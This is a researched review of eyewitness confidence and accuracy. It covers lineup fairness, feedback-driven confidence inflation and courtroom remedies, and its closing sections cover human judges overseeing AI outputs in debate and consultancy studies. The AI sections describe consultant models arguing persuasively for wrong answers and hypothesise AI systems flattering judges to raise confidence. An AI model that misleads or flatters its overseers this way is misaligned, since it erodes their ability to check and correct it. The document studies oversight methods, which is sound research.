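Both results depend on innocent suspects resembling the culprit no more than the fillers do. If innocent suspects resembled the culprit more closely, witnesses would pick them more often than any one filler, and the calculation would miss many of the errors. Steblay and Wells raised this concern about the Houston lineups in 2020, although Wells had co-written the 2017 paper that relied on those lineups. Fitzgerald and colleagues raised it again in 2023.

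Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, responded with two new analyses. In one, they used a model that allowed innocent suspects to match witnesses' memories better than fillers did. It fitted the Houston data no better than the original model. They had confirmed that the new model could detect bias in sets of at least 100,000 simulated decisions, but the Houston data included only 348 real decisions, so the model might have missed a modest bias.

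In the other analysis, Wixted and Mickes compared Houston with a laboratory experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in which 6,230 people saw similar lineups. Suspect identifications made with high confidence were about 97% correct in both studies, assuming that half of the lineups contained the culprit. They also gave the model the laboratory data without the information about who was guilty. It estimated that the culprit was in 45% of the simultaneous lineups (the true figure was 50%) and 60% of the sequential ones (the true figure was 61%). This is good evidence that the method works for fair lineups, but it cannot show that the Houston lineups were fair.

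### How unfair lineups produce confident mistakes

Several experiments have tested what happens when the suspect stands out. Wetmore and colleagues (2015) showed people a video of a crime, then tested them with a lineup of six either immediately or 48 hours later. Some lineups were fair, and others were biased against the innocent suspect.

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) used culprits with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature. In the fair lineups, either every face had it or the researchers covered that area on every face.

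Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) tried an extreme version. They made the innocent suspect's photograph by slightly changing the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape in the culprit's own photograph, so he looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did.

Accuracy at the highest level of confidence was:

| Experiment | Fair lineups | Unfair lineups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wetmore and colleagues | 100% | 80% |
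| Colloff and colleagues | about 86% | about 66% |
| Mickes, Flowe and Wixted | not tested in this experiment | about 70% |

At worst, about a third of the most confident suspect identifications were wrong. The 86% accuracy for fair lineups in the second experiment is also well below the usual figure. Wixted and Wells could not explain the shortfall, and took it as a sign that researchers do not fully understand what determines accuracy at high confidence.

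Some of the damage occurs because implausible fillers don't draw mistaken picks away from the innocent suspect. They can also make witnesses more confident in a mistaken pick, which researchers call the dud effect. When Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) added fillers who looked nothing like the culprit, witnesses who picked an innocent person resembling him were more confident in their choice. This suggests that witnesses judge a face partly by how much better it fits than the others.

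Police can produce an unfair lineup even when they try to make a fair one. In another part of the Houston study, mock witnesses found the lineups somewhat biased, and the researchers excluded those lineups from their main analysis.

There is less evidence about the other four conditions. Wixted and Wells acknowledged that nobody had investigated in detail how breaking them affects accuracy at high confidence. In a commentary, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) stressed that Wixted and Wells claimed only that poor procedures can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, not that every one does. Showups, in which police show a witness a single suspect, support their point. According to Wixted and Mickes, confidence still predicts accuracy in showups, but highly confident identifications are only about 80% correct.

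### Objections from Loftus, Berkowitz and others

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her research on false memories, was among the first to respond to the 2017 paper. She and Greenspan credited it with important new findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. Three years later she co-wrote a more critical paper, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), *Convicting with confidence?*

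Berkowitz and colleagues agree that a witness's confidence in court is unreliable and that a hesitant first identification may be a serious warning. They object to the idea that "confidence trumps all", which they find in the work and testimony of several researchers. They cite a 2019 New York trial where Wixted told the jury that a witness's confidence on the first test was the most important factor.

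One of their disagreements with Wixted is about the DNA exonerations. He and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that in none of these cases was a witness both mistaken and highly confident at first. They based this on data collected by the law professor Brandon Garrett, who is one of the authors of *Convicting with confidence?* and rejects their reading. Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 cases of mistaken identification:

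| What the trial records showed | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Witness first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody | 64 |
| Witness recalled having been unsure at first | 34 |
| Witness said they never saw the culprit's face | 15 |
| At least one of these problems | 91 |

The records for the other 70 cases do not show how confident the witnesses were at first. The police recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases, and witnesses' trial testimony about their earlier confidence may have been wrong. The exonerations therefore show that many mistaken witnesses began with doubts, but not how often witnesses were confident and wrong from the start.

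Berkowitz and colleagues also question whether the police can be sure that a lineup is the first test of a witness's memory. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a shop clerk. The clerk sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a different assault, decides that he is the attacker, and later picks him from a police lineup with high confidence. Even if the police ran the lineup perfectly, the photograph had already influenced the clerk.

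In 321 (46%) of the 703 exonerations in a national registry that involved mistaken eyewitnesses, the innocent person first came under suspicion because of an eyewitness's memory, for example through a description or a chance sighting in the street. A witness's memory therefore often affects a case before the lineup, although these witnesses had not necessarily all seen the suspect again by then. Wixted and Mickes accept that high confidence is unlikely to be reliable when something has contaminated the memory before the lineup.

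Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), whom Berkowitz and colleagues quote, also warn that a long delay or very dim light might combine with a witness's assumptions about whether the culprit is in the lineup, and affect confidence in ways that researchers cannot predict. Even when the police follow every recommendation, they cannot be certain that a particular lineup is unbiased.

### Whether a poor view makes confident witnesses less accurate

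Witnesses who see the culprit briefly or from far away make more mistakes overall. It is less clear whether the few who are still highly confident do too. Wixted and Wells thought they might not, because people with a weak memory should notice that no face matches it well. In an experiment by Palmer and colleagues (2013), people who had seen a stranger for 5 seconds remembered him less well than those who had seen him for 90 seconds, but highly confident identifications were about equally accurate in both groups. Other studies found much the same for long delays, the presence of a weapon, and culprits of a different race from the witness.

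Semmler and colleagues (2018) proposed an explanation called likelihood ratio theory. Witnesses know roughly how good their view was, and after a poor one they require a closer match before they claim to be sure. If the theory is right, a poor view should make confident identifications much rarer but only slightly less accurate.

Giacona and colleagues (2021) challenged this with the Houston data, concluding that a poor view reduces accuracy even when confidence is high. They counted a view as poor if the witness had two or more disadvantages, such as bad lighting, and as good otherwise. Among highly confident witnesses who picked someone, 87% of those with a good view picked the suspect, compared with 71% of those with a poor view.

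Wixted and Mickes reply that these percentages measure how often witnesses avoided fillers, while a court wants to know how often an identified suspect is guilty. They found viewing conditions in laboratory data from Ayala and colleagues that gave almost the same percentages, 88% and 73%, yet suspect identifications in those conditions were 98% and 96% correct. The simple rule of dividing filler picks by five gives a slightly larger difference for the Houston witnesses, about 97% with a good view and 92% with a poor one. That rule overestimates the errors, because some of those picks came from lineups with a guilty suspect. On either calculation, the loss of accuracy is much smaller than the drop from 87% to 71%.

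In the same laboratory data, about a third of the people who saw the culprit from a simulated distance of 10 feet identified the suspect with high confidence, but fewer than 3% did so at 210 feet. High-confidence identifications were still very accurate at most distances, though accuracy fell to 89% at the longest. This is close to what Semmler and colleagues predicted.

Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) found a much larger effect. At a simulated distance of 3 metres, about 97% of about 121 highly confident suspect identifications were correct. At 20 metres, there were only 19 such identifications, and 63% were correct. Wixted and Mickes argue that with so few identifications, a handful of careless participants could have distorted the result. They add that real witnesses who did not get a good look can decline to view a lineup.

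Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Wixted and Mickes divided the number of filler picks by six to estimate how many people picked an innocent suspect. Working backwards from their rounded figures gives roughly 20 people in the 3-metre group and roughly 40 in the 20-metre group who confidently picked a wrong face from a lineup without the culprit. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so careless participants should have been about equally common in both.

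In the most recent test, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, 213 adults and 842 children watched a theft through a virtual reality headset for 6 or 34 seconds, then tried to identify both thieves. Every age group did poorly. Adults picked someone with the highest level of confidence only eight times, and all eight picks were fillers, but eight cases are too few to estimate an accuracy rate. Among children aged 5 to 8, suspect identifications made with the highest confidence were right only about half the time, though Wixted and Wells had limited their claim to adults.

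The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. The virtual-reality researchers interpret "remarkably accurate" as at least 95% correct. By that standard, 89% correct at 210 feet counts against Wixted and Wells, but Wixted and Mickes emphasise that it is far above the 50% expected by chance. Both sides agree that confident identifications become rare when memory is very weak. Wixted and Mickes think it is unresolved whether the few that still occur in extreme conditions are accurate, because the only evidence comes from laboratory studies with very few such identifications.

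### From an average to a particular witness

Even if 97% were the right average for a police force's lineups, it would not be the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with guilty pleas. Suppose witnesses confidently identify 10,000 suspects and are right about 98% of them. If 97% of the guilty suspects plead guilty and all the innocent ones go to trial, the courts will try 294 guilty people and 200 innocent ones, so the confident witnesses will be right in only about 60% of trials. Wixted and Wells got 96% under different assumptions about who faces prosecution and who pleads guilty, so the effect could be large or small.

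The National Academies guide for American courts, part of the 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, describes the relationship between confidence and accuracy as nuanced. It cites Wixted and Wells for the view that a first statement of confidence may indicate accuracy under some well-defined conditions, but warns that people often feel sure of vivid memories of emotional events even when the details are wrong. Experts can estimate how accurate witnesses tend to be under known conditions, but the guide discourages them from giving a numerical probability that a specific witness is right, because every case involves too many unknowns.

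Wixted and Mickes recommend considering confidence together with other evidence, including how quickly the witness chose and the words the witness used to express confidence. They also reject the idea that confidence outweighs everything else.

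## How confidence rises without a gain in accuracy

Jennifer Thompson was hesitant when she chose Ronald Cotton's photograph but certain at the trial. In between, the police confirmed her choice and showed her a live lineup. Cotton was the only suspect in it, so his was probably the only face she had already studied. In 2000, when she knew that Cotton was innocent, she wrote in the *New York Times* about her first identification: "I was completely confident. I was sure." Wixted and Wells point out that she had in fact hesitated, which she had since forgotten.

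By the trial, the victim in the Uriah Courtney case had also become certain, and according to the National Academies guide, the passing driver had no doubts either.

Confidence inflation is a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. It differs from overconfidence at the first judgment, before anyone has influenced the person. The eight adults in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* who picked fillers with the highest confidence were overconfident in that sense. Thompson was not, because her first statement was suitably hesitant. Consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct for. Inflation is harder, because two people who both report 90% may have started at different levels, one at 60% and the other at 90%.

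### Feedback after the choice

Wells and Bradfield published the first experiments on this kind of inflation in 1998. Witnesses tried to identify a culprit from a lineup that did not include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters then randomly divided the witnesses into three groups. They told one group "Good, you identified the suspect," told another that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told the third nothing. All the witnesses then said how certain they had been when they chose. Compared with the group that heard nothing, praised witnesses remembered being more certain, and those told they were wrong remembered being less certain.

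Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, repeated the experiment with 253 students. The students watched a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft. An experimenter told them that the object was a bomb and asked them to pick the man from six photographs, none of which showed him. Some students received feedback immediately and others 48 hours later. Confirming feedback again raised the certainty that students remembered having, though this time disconfirming feedback did not lower it. The delay made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to weaken the effect by giving students time to form their own opinion of how sure they were.

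Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, pooled 20 published studies totaling about 7,000 participants. Among mistaken witnesses, 29% of those who received confirming feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback. On average, confirming feedback raised their confidence by about one standard deviation.

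Feedback also changed what witnesses said about the crime itself. *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a slide presentation, lists the size of each effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Question to the witness | Effect of confirming feedback (*d*) |
| --- | --- |
| How certain were you? | 0.98 |
| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 |
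| How good a basis did you have for the identification? | 0.90 |
| How easy was the identification? | 0.86 |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 |
| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.98 means the average witness who received feedback remembers more certainty than about 84% of those who did not.

The effects on view and attention create a problem for American courts. When the police have used a suggestive procedure, a court may still admit the identification if it seems reliable. Judges assess reliability partly by how certain the witness was, how good the view was and how much attention the witness paid. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, points out that confirming feedback inflates the witness's reports of all three, so an officer's improper remark can help get the identification admitted.

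In most of these experiments the witnesses were students, and in some the experimenter pressed them to choose somebody. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, Wright and Skagerberg (2007) questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom before and after the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. The feedback changed these witnesses' answers too.

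### Why confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy

Feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of correct ones, so courts can't allow for it by assuming the same increase in every witness. The usual explanation is that witnesses who recognised the culprit can draw on that experience when asked how sure they were, while those who picked the wrong face have no such experience and rely more on the feedback.

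A rough calculation shows how much confirming feedback can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 mistaken witnesses, and that 40 of the correct ones (an invented figure) are at least 80% confident before any feedback. The meta-analysis suggests that about 6 of the mistaken witnesses will be that confident too, so 40 of the 46 confident witnesses (87%) are right. After confirming feedback, 29 of the mistaken witnesses are confident. If 55 of the correct witnesses are too, only 65% of the confident witnesses are right. Even if all 100 correct witnesses became confident, the figure would be 78%.

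There is less agreement about what happens when other people decide whether to believe the witness. In an experiment Smalarz and Wells published in 2014, observers watched videotaped testimony from correct and mistaken witnesses. They believed 70% of the correct witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had received confirming feedback.

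Smalarz did not find this effect a year later in a study with 240 witnesses and 162 observers. Feedback raised the overall share of witnesses that observers believed from 49.7% to 58.5%. But observers could still tell correct witnesses from mistaken ones, and feedback did not noticeably reduce their ability to do so. The evidence that feedback inflates witnesses' confidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stops observers from recognising mistaken witnesses.

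### Influence without explicit feedback

A lineup administrator can affect a witness's confidence without commenting on the choice. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), in *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, randomly assigned 104 psychology students to be witnesses or interviewers. The witnesses watched a video of a theft, and the interviewers then showed them a lineup that did not contain the thief. The experimenters led some interviewers to believe that a particular person in the lineup was the thief, and told the other interviewers nothing. Witnesses who picked the person their interviewer expected were much more confident than witnesses whose interviewer had no expectation.

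The interviewers were told not to depart from their script, but videotapes showed that their tone and body language after the witness's choice varied with what they expected. All the interviewers thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

A similar earlier experiment had a weaker result. Garrioch (1997), in *By George, I Think You've Got It*, compared four groups of 20 to 23 witnesses. None of the three groups whose interviewers had an expectation differed significantly from the fourth, whose interviewers had none. The only clear difference was that witnesses who picked the expected person were more confident than those who picked someone who looked similar. Garrioch suggested that the student interviewers lacked a police officer's authority and cared less about the outcome, since their only reward was a handful of sweets. If so, real officers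 could influence witnesses more than students did.

News about other witnesses has a similar effect. In *The Malleability of Eyewitness Confidence*, Luus and Wells (1994) staged 70 thefts, each in front of two unsuspecting people. The two then tried separately to pick the thief from a set of photographs that did not include the thief, and 96% of the witnesses picked an innocent person. The experimenters gave most of these mistaken witnesses an invented account of what their partner had done. Witnesses became more confident if they heard that their partner had picked the same person, and less confident if they heard that their partner had picked somebody else or nobody.

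Some witnesses later heard that this information was wrong. *Eyewitness confidence*, the dissertation that describes the experiments in more detail, reports that the correction removed the original effect in only one of the conditions.

It can be rational for a witness to become more confident on hearing that another witness chose the same face, because an independent choice is evidence that the person is guilty. But a court wants each witness to report only what that witness remembers. If the first witness's confidence already reflects the second witness's choice, a jury that hears from both will count that choice twice.

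Studies have found that witnesses also become more confident after seeing the suspect again or answering the same questions several times. In 1981, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay staged a theft, asked witnesses to identify the thief, and warned those who picked somebody that they would be cross-examined. Half of them then rehearsed their answers with a "prosecutor", while the others waited for 25 minutes. The witnesses who rehearsed became more confident, and the increase was largest among those who had picked the wrong person. After rehearsal, confidence no longer seemed to predict accuracy. Wixted and Wells think that rehearsal makes a memory more vivid and easier to recall, so it feels more true even when it is false.

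### Why witnesses cannot correct for the influence

Witnesses could discount feedback if they knew how much it had affected them, but they usually don't know. When Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses whether the feedback might have influenced their answers about confidence, most said no. Feedback had affected these witnesses as much as those who said yes.

People may admit to some influence when pressed. In a study by Smalarz, Norris and Wells, a cross-examiner challenged witnesses who had received feedback a few minutes earlier. All of them reported the feedback when asked directly, and 84% accepted that it might have affected at least some of their answers. Observers who watched the cross-examination still believed mistaken witnesses as often as correct ones. Real witnesses may face such questions only months or years later, when they are less likely to remember the feedback.

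Witnesses also cannot recover their earlier confidence by thinking back. Wells and colleagues argue that people do not normally store a separate memory of how sure they were. A witness who is asked later works it out from whatever information is available, including the feedback. They may reason, for example, that they must have had a good view because their identification was apparently right.

Once people have given an answer, they tend to stick to it. Some of the students in the 2003 experiment rated their confidence on the first day and again 48 hours later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.94 for those who received no feedback and 0.88 for those who received confirming feedback, so inflated ratings were almost as stable as uninflated ones. A witness's consistency over time therefore does not show that the original confidence was justified.

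### How well the remedies work

Double-blind testing removes the most direct source of inflation, because the officer cannot signal that the choice was right. In a 2013 survey of 1,377 American police agencies, only 31% used double-blind lineups. Even after a double-blind lineup, the witness may get feedback from a detective or another witness, or may infer that the choice was right after learning that prosecutors have charged the suspect.

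A blind administrator can also influence the witness during the procedure. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021), witnesses knew that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. The administrator, who was working with the researchers, still affected whom they chose and how confident they were by making remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2."

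Administrators who work with several witnesses may also form their own suspicions. In *A Problem with Double-Blind Photospread Procedures*, Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill (2005) had 50 administrators show the same photographs first to an actor and then to a real participant. The actor's apparent confidence about a photograph affected the participant's choice. Using a new administrator for each witness would prevent this.

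Asking witnesses how confident they are before they receive any feedback creates a record that later events cannot alter. It might also make their confidence more resistant to feedback, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections*, a 1999 experiment by Wells and Bradfield with 156 mistaken witnesses, some spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view or attention before they received feedback. Wells and colleagues later wrote that this largely erased the effect of feedback, but Smalarz describes the same experiment as protecting only some of the witnesses' answers. In a 2009 study by Quinlivan and colleagues, an early question about certainty gave partial protection at first, but the feedback effect returned after a week.

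Video preserves more than a written statement does. As Smalarz notes, two witnesses can both say "pretty certain" while one sounds sure and the other doubtful. To test whether video helps observers, she filmed witnesses answering questions before any feedback, then showed some observers these recordings along with the witnesses' later testimony. The early answers contained useful information, because experimenters who did not know which witnesses were correct gave the correct ones higher ratings. But observers who saw the early recordings were no better than the other observers at telling correct witnesses from mistaken ones. This was not a decisive test of the remedy, because feedback had not reduced observers' ability to tell witnesses apart in that study.

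Warnings have done little. Garrioch and Brimacombe's interviewers influenced witnesses despite their instructions. New Jersey's courts gave jurors detailed instructions about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* found that the instruction made jurors more doubtful of identifications in general, but no better at telling strong ones from weak ones.

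None of these remedies reliably prevents confidence inflation. If juries rely only on a witness's first statement of confidence, as Wixted and Wells recommend, the later inflation at least does not affect the verdict.

### Where people who judge AI outputs might meet the same influences

All of the experiments above tested witnesses or people who evaluate witnesses. These are hypotheses about judges of AI outputs:

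- A judge who learns that a verdict matched the developer's own answer may become more confident in similar verdicts without judging any better, and may remember having been surer of the original verdict.
- An AI system that praises the judge's reasoning whenever the judge leans towards its answer may have the same effect as an interviewer who expects the witness to pick a particular face.
- Judges who see their colleagues' verdicts before rating their own confidence may give higher ratings when the colleagues agree, even if those colleagues made the same mistake.
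- A claim that an AI system repeats over several rounds of a debate may become more convincing because it is familiar, even if the system adds no new evidence.
- Writing out a justification before giving a confidence rating may work like rehearsal for cross-examination and make a wrong verdict feel more certain.
- Judges who rate their confidence only at the end of a session may be unable to recall how sure they were when they gave each verdict.

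## What experiments show about confidence in judging AI outputs

Several research teams have asked people judging an AI system's answers how sure they were. Their confidence usually gave some indication of their accuracy, but it often rose when accuracy did not. The most detailed record comes from people who spent weeks checking answers from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023.

### Checking GPT-4's answers

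For the main study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Most of the freelancers had no professional experience in these subjects.

For each question, participants used a slider three times to estimate how probable each answer was. They made the first estimate unaided, and the second after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They made the third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. About half of the participants also saw a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

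GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants who saw the list were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time, so both groups would have done just as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%, though their scores varied widely and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random.

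Recchia and colleagues analysed the estimates as log odds. If p is the probability that a participant gives to an answer,

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log odds are 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%. Among participants without the list, the average log odds on the right answer rose by 1.17 between the first estimate and the last, which would take someone from 50% to 76%. Much of the rise came during the online research, so on average the research moved people towards the truth.

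That average includes the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On those questions, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after the research meant to test it. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so a larger rise was some evidence that the answer was correct.

Many participants said they trusted GPT-4 more because they had found nothing that contradicted it. One of them, who became more confident in a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

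### Why confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen

One person can reasonably become surer of a wrong answer after an honest search. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts out 75% confident that the AI is right and finds no contradiction should become 83% confident, even if the AI is wrong. Someone who finds a contradiction should drop to 27%.

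Across many wrong answers, however, the drops should outweigh the rises. In this example, 60% of the people checking a wrong answer go up to 83% and 40% go down to 27%, so their average falls from 75% to about 60%. The same holds in general. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence E should change the log odds on the AI's answer by

ln(P(E if the AI is right) ÷ P(E if the AI is wrong))

When the AI is wrong, this quantity can't average more than zero as long as the person knows how likely each kind of evidence is. The participants' average went up, which suggests that they misjudged how informative their searches were. They may have expected a search to expose errors more often than it did.

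Recchia and colleagues also suspect that participants' confidence grew whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even claims that had no bearing on the choice. In one Lojban question, both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the verb. Yet GPT-4 listed the shared opening as something to check. Confirming it would make GPT-4 look reliable without showing which option was right.

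Everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually misleading search results could have raised the average.

GPT-4's judges still did better than the eyewitnesses who rehearsed for cross-examination, since their confidence rose more when the model's answer was right.

The list of things to look up did not help. People who had it moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards its right ones. Subject experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. They thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

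Better incentives did not remove the problem either. Recchia and colleagues ran the study in two waves and offered the 39 people in the second a $15 bonus for each correct answer. In the first wave, people with the list were slightly less accurate than people without it, and this difference disappeared in the second. But people in the second wave also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

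### Reading arguments for both answers

Before the main study, the same team tried another way of helping judges. They had 192 people each answer four questions on the same subjects while chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of the participants could first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate. Nobody was allowed to search the internet.

The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the chat, those who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The 69% is significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 achieved alone.

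Seeing both arguments made people more cautious. The odds they gave GPT-3.5's answer roughly tripled during the conversation, while the odds given by people who had not seen the arguments rose about fivefold. In an unplanned analysis, the group that saw both arguments was also more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong.

Yet this group did worse on the Brier score, a common measure of how good people's probabilities are. If C is the probability somebody gives to an answer, and A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

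Brier score = average of (C − A)²

The average score, where lower is better, was 0.376 for people who had seen both arguments and 0.329 for those who had not. Recchia and colleagues explain that people without the arguments did better because they usually deferred to GPT-3.5 with high confidence, and GPT-3.5 was usually right. They warn that the result may not hold where the AI is less reliable.

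A judge can therefore get a good Brier score by trusting a model that is usually right, without being able to spot its mistakes. To learn whether judges can spot them, a developer has to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple aids they tested, on two-choice questions that were very hard for the judges. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they expect that experts might show less confirmation bias. They also knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with a leading model.

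### Knowing when to defer

Earlier evidence had looked more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought these tactics had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and came to doubt this. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong one sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and with about 15% lower odds when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

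Cross-examination may therefore have done little. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own answers when they knew them and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error in the model's reasoning. Say a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and a model gets 60 right, including 18 of those 30. Together they get 72, the person's 30 plus 42 from the model. If a better model gets 90 right, including all 30 that the person knows, the person's answers no longer raise the score.

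The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. On the experiment's other task, which involved questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. They did not analyse participants' confidence on either task, although the strategy depends on confidence because people have to recognise which answers they know.

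### Debates between people

Experiments on debate have also recorded how sure judges were. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, mostly students from New York University's debate team, stand in for future AI systems. The debaters could read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it from their arguments and the short passages they quoted.

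The judges gave a probability for each answer after every round, and the researchers scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Scores are at most 0, and higher is better. The rule rewards honest probabilities. Leaving aside the cost of continuing, a judge who is right nine times out of ten averages −0.47 by saying 90% every time, and only −0.68 by saying 99%. The judges could see what they would score in either case before they submitted an answer, and they learned the right answer after each debate.

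Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debate judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were very sure. In a third of their mistakes, the judge had ended the debate too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

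When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy. They thought GPT-4 might not yet have been skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), 21 people judged arguments by language models. They were slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, and their accuracy and Brier scores varied less from judge to judge in debates. Most of the extra variation in consultancies came from cases where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, which some judges handled much better than others.

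Kenton and colleagues published a wide-ranging comparison of debate and consultancy in the same year, but they used language models as judges, so it provides no evidence about human confidence.

### GPT-4o on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant and had source documents to cite. The judges could question it over three rounds.

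Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy changed it from 61% to 60%. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for a wrong one, only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

Hesitant judges were easier to mislead in consultancies. Among judges who were right at first but rated their confidence at 40% or less, 41% had switched to the wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. Among those who were right at first with a confidence of 70% or more, 27% had switched after a consultancy and 13% after a debate.

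The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Under the usual formula, someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they gave ratings above 80%.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate improves calibration. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and debate judges were right more often. If every judge in both conditions had given a confidence of 80%, the difference in accuracy alone would have produced scores of about 0.22 for debate and 0.28 for the other condition. That difference would account for more than half of the observed gap in Brier scores.

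Changes in confidence are better evidence that consultancy misled people about how much they knew. Among judges with mainstream views who gave the wrong answer both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy but by only about 10 after debate.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on science and technology

The newest of these experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 507 people on ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic airliners and quantum computers. Each person chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, took part in one session, and then answered again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic passenger aircraft.

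Some participants read a debate and then discussed the question, either with other participants or with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their "before" figures in the table were recorded after the debate but before the discussion.

| Activity | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
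| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 63% | 62% | 66 | 71 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 54% | 57% | 71 | 76 |

Consultancy raised confidence the most but did not improve accuracy. After consultancy, 22.5% of people went from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right, so the changes roughly cancelled out. After a debate, only 4% went from right to wrong and 21% from wrong to right.

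The benefit of debate is less certain than these figures suggest. By chance, the debate group started less accurate than a coin toss, which left more room for improvement. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the standard error of that difference is between seven and eight points because there were so few people. The rise in confidence after consultancy is much clearer, since a change that large would almost never occur by chance.

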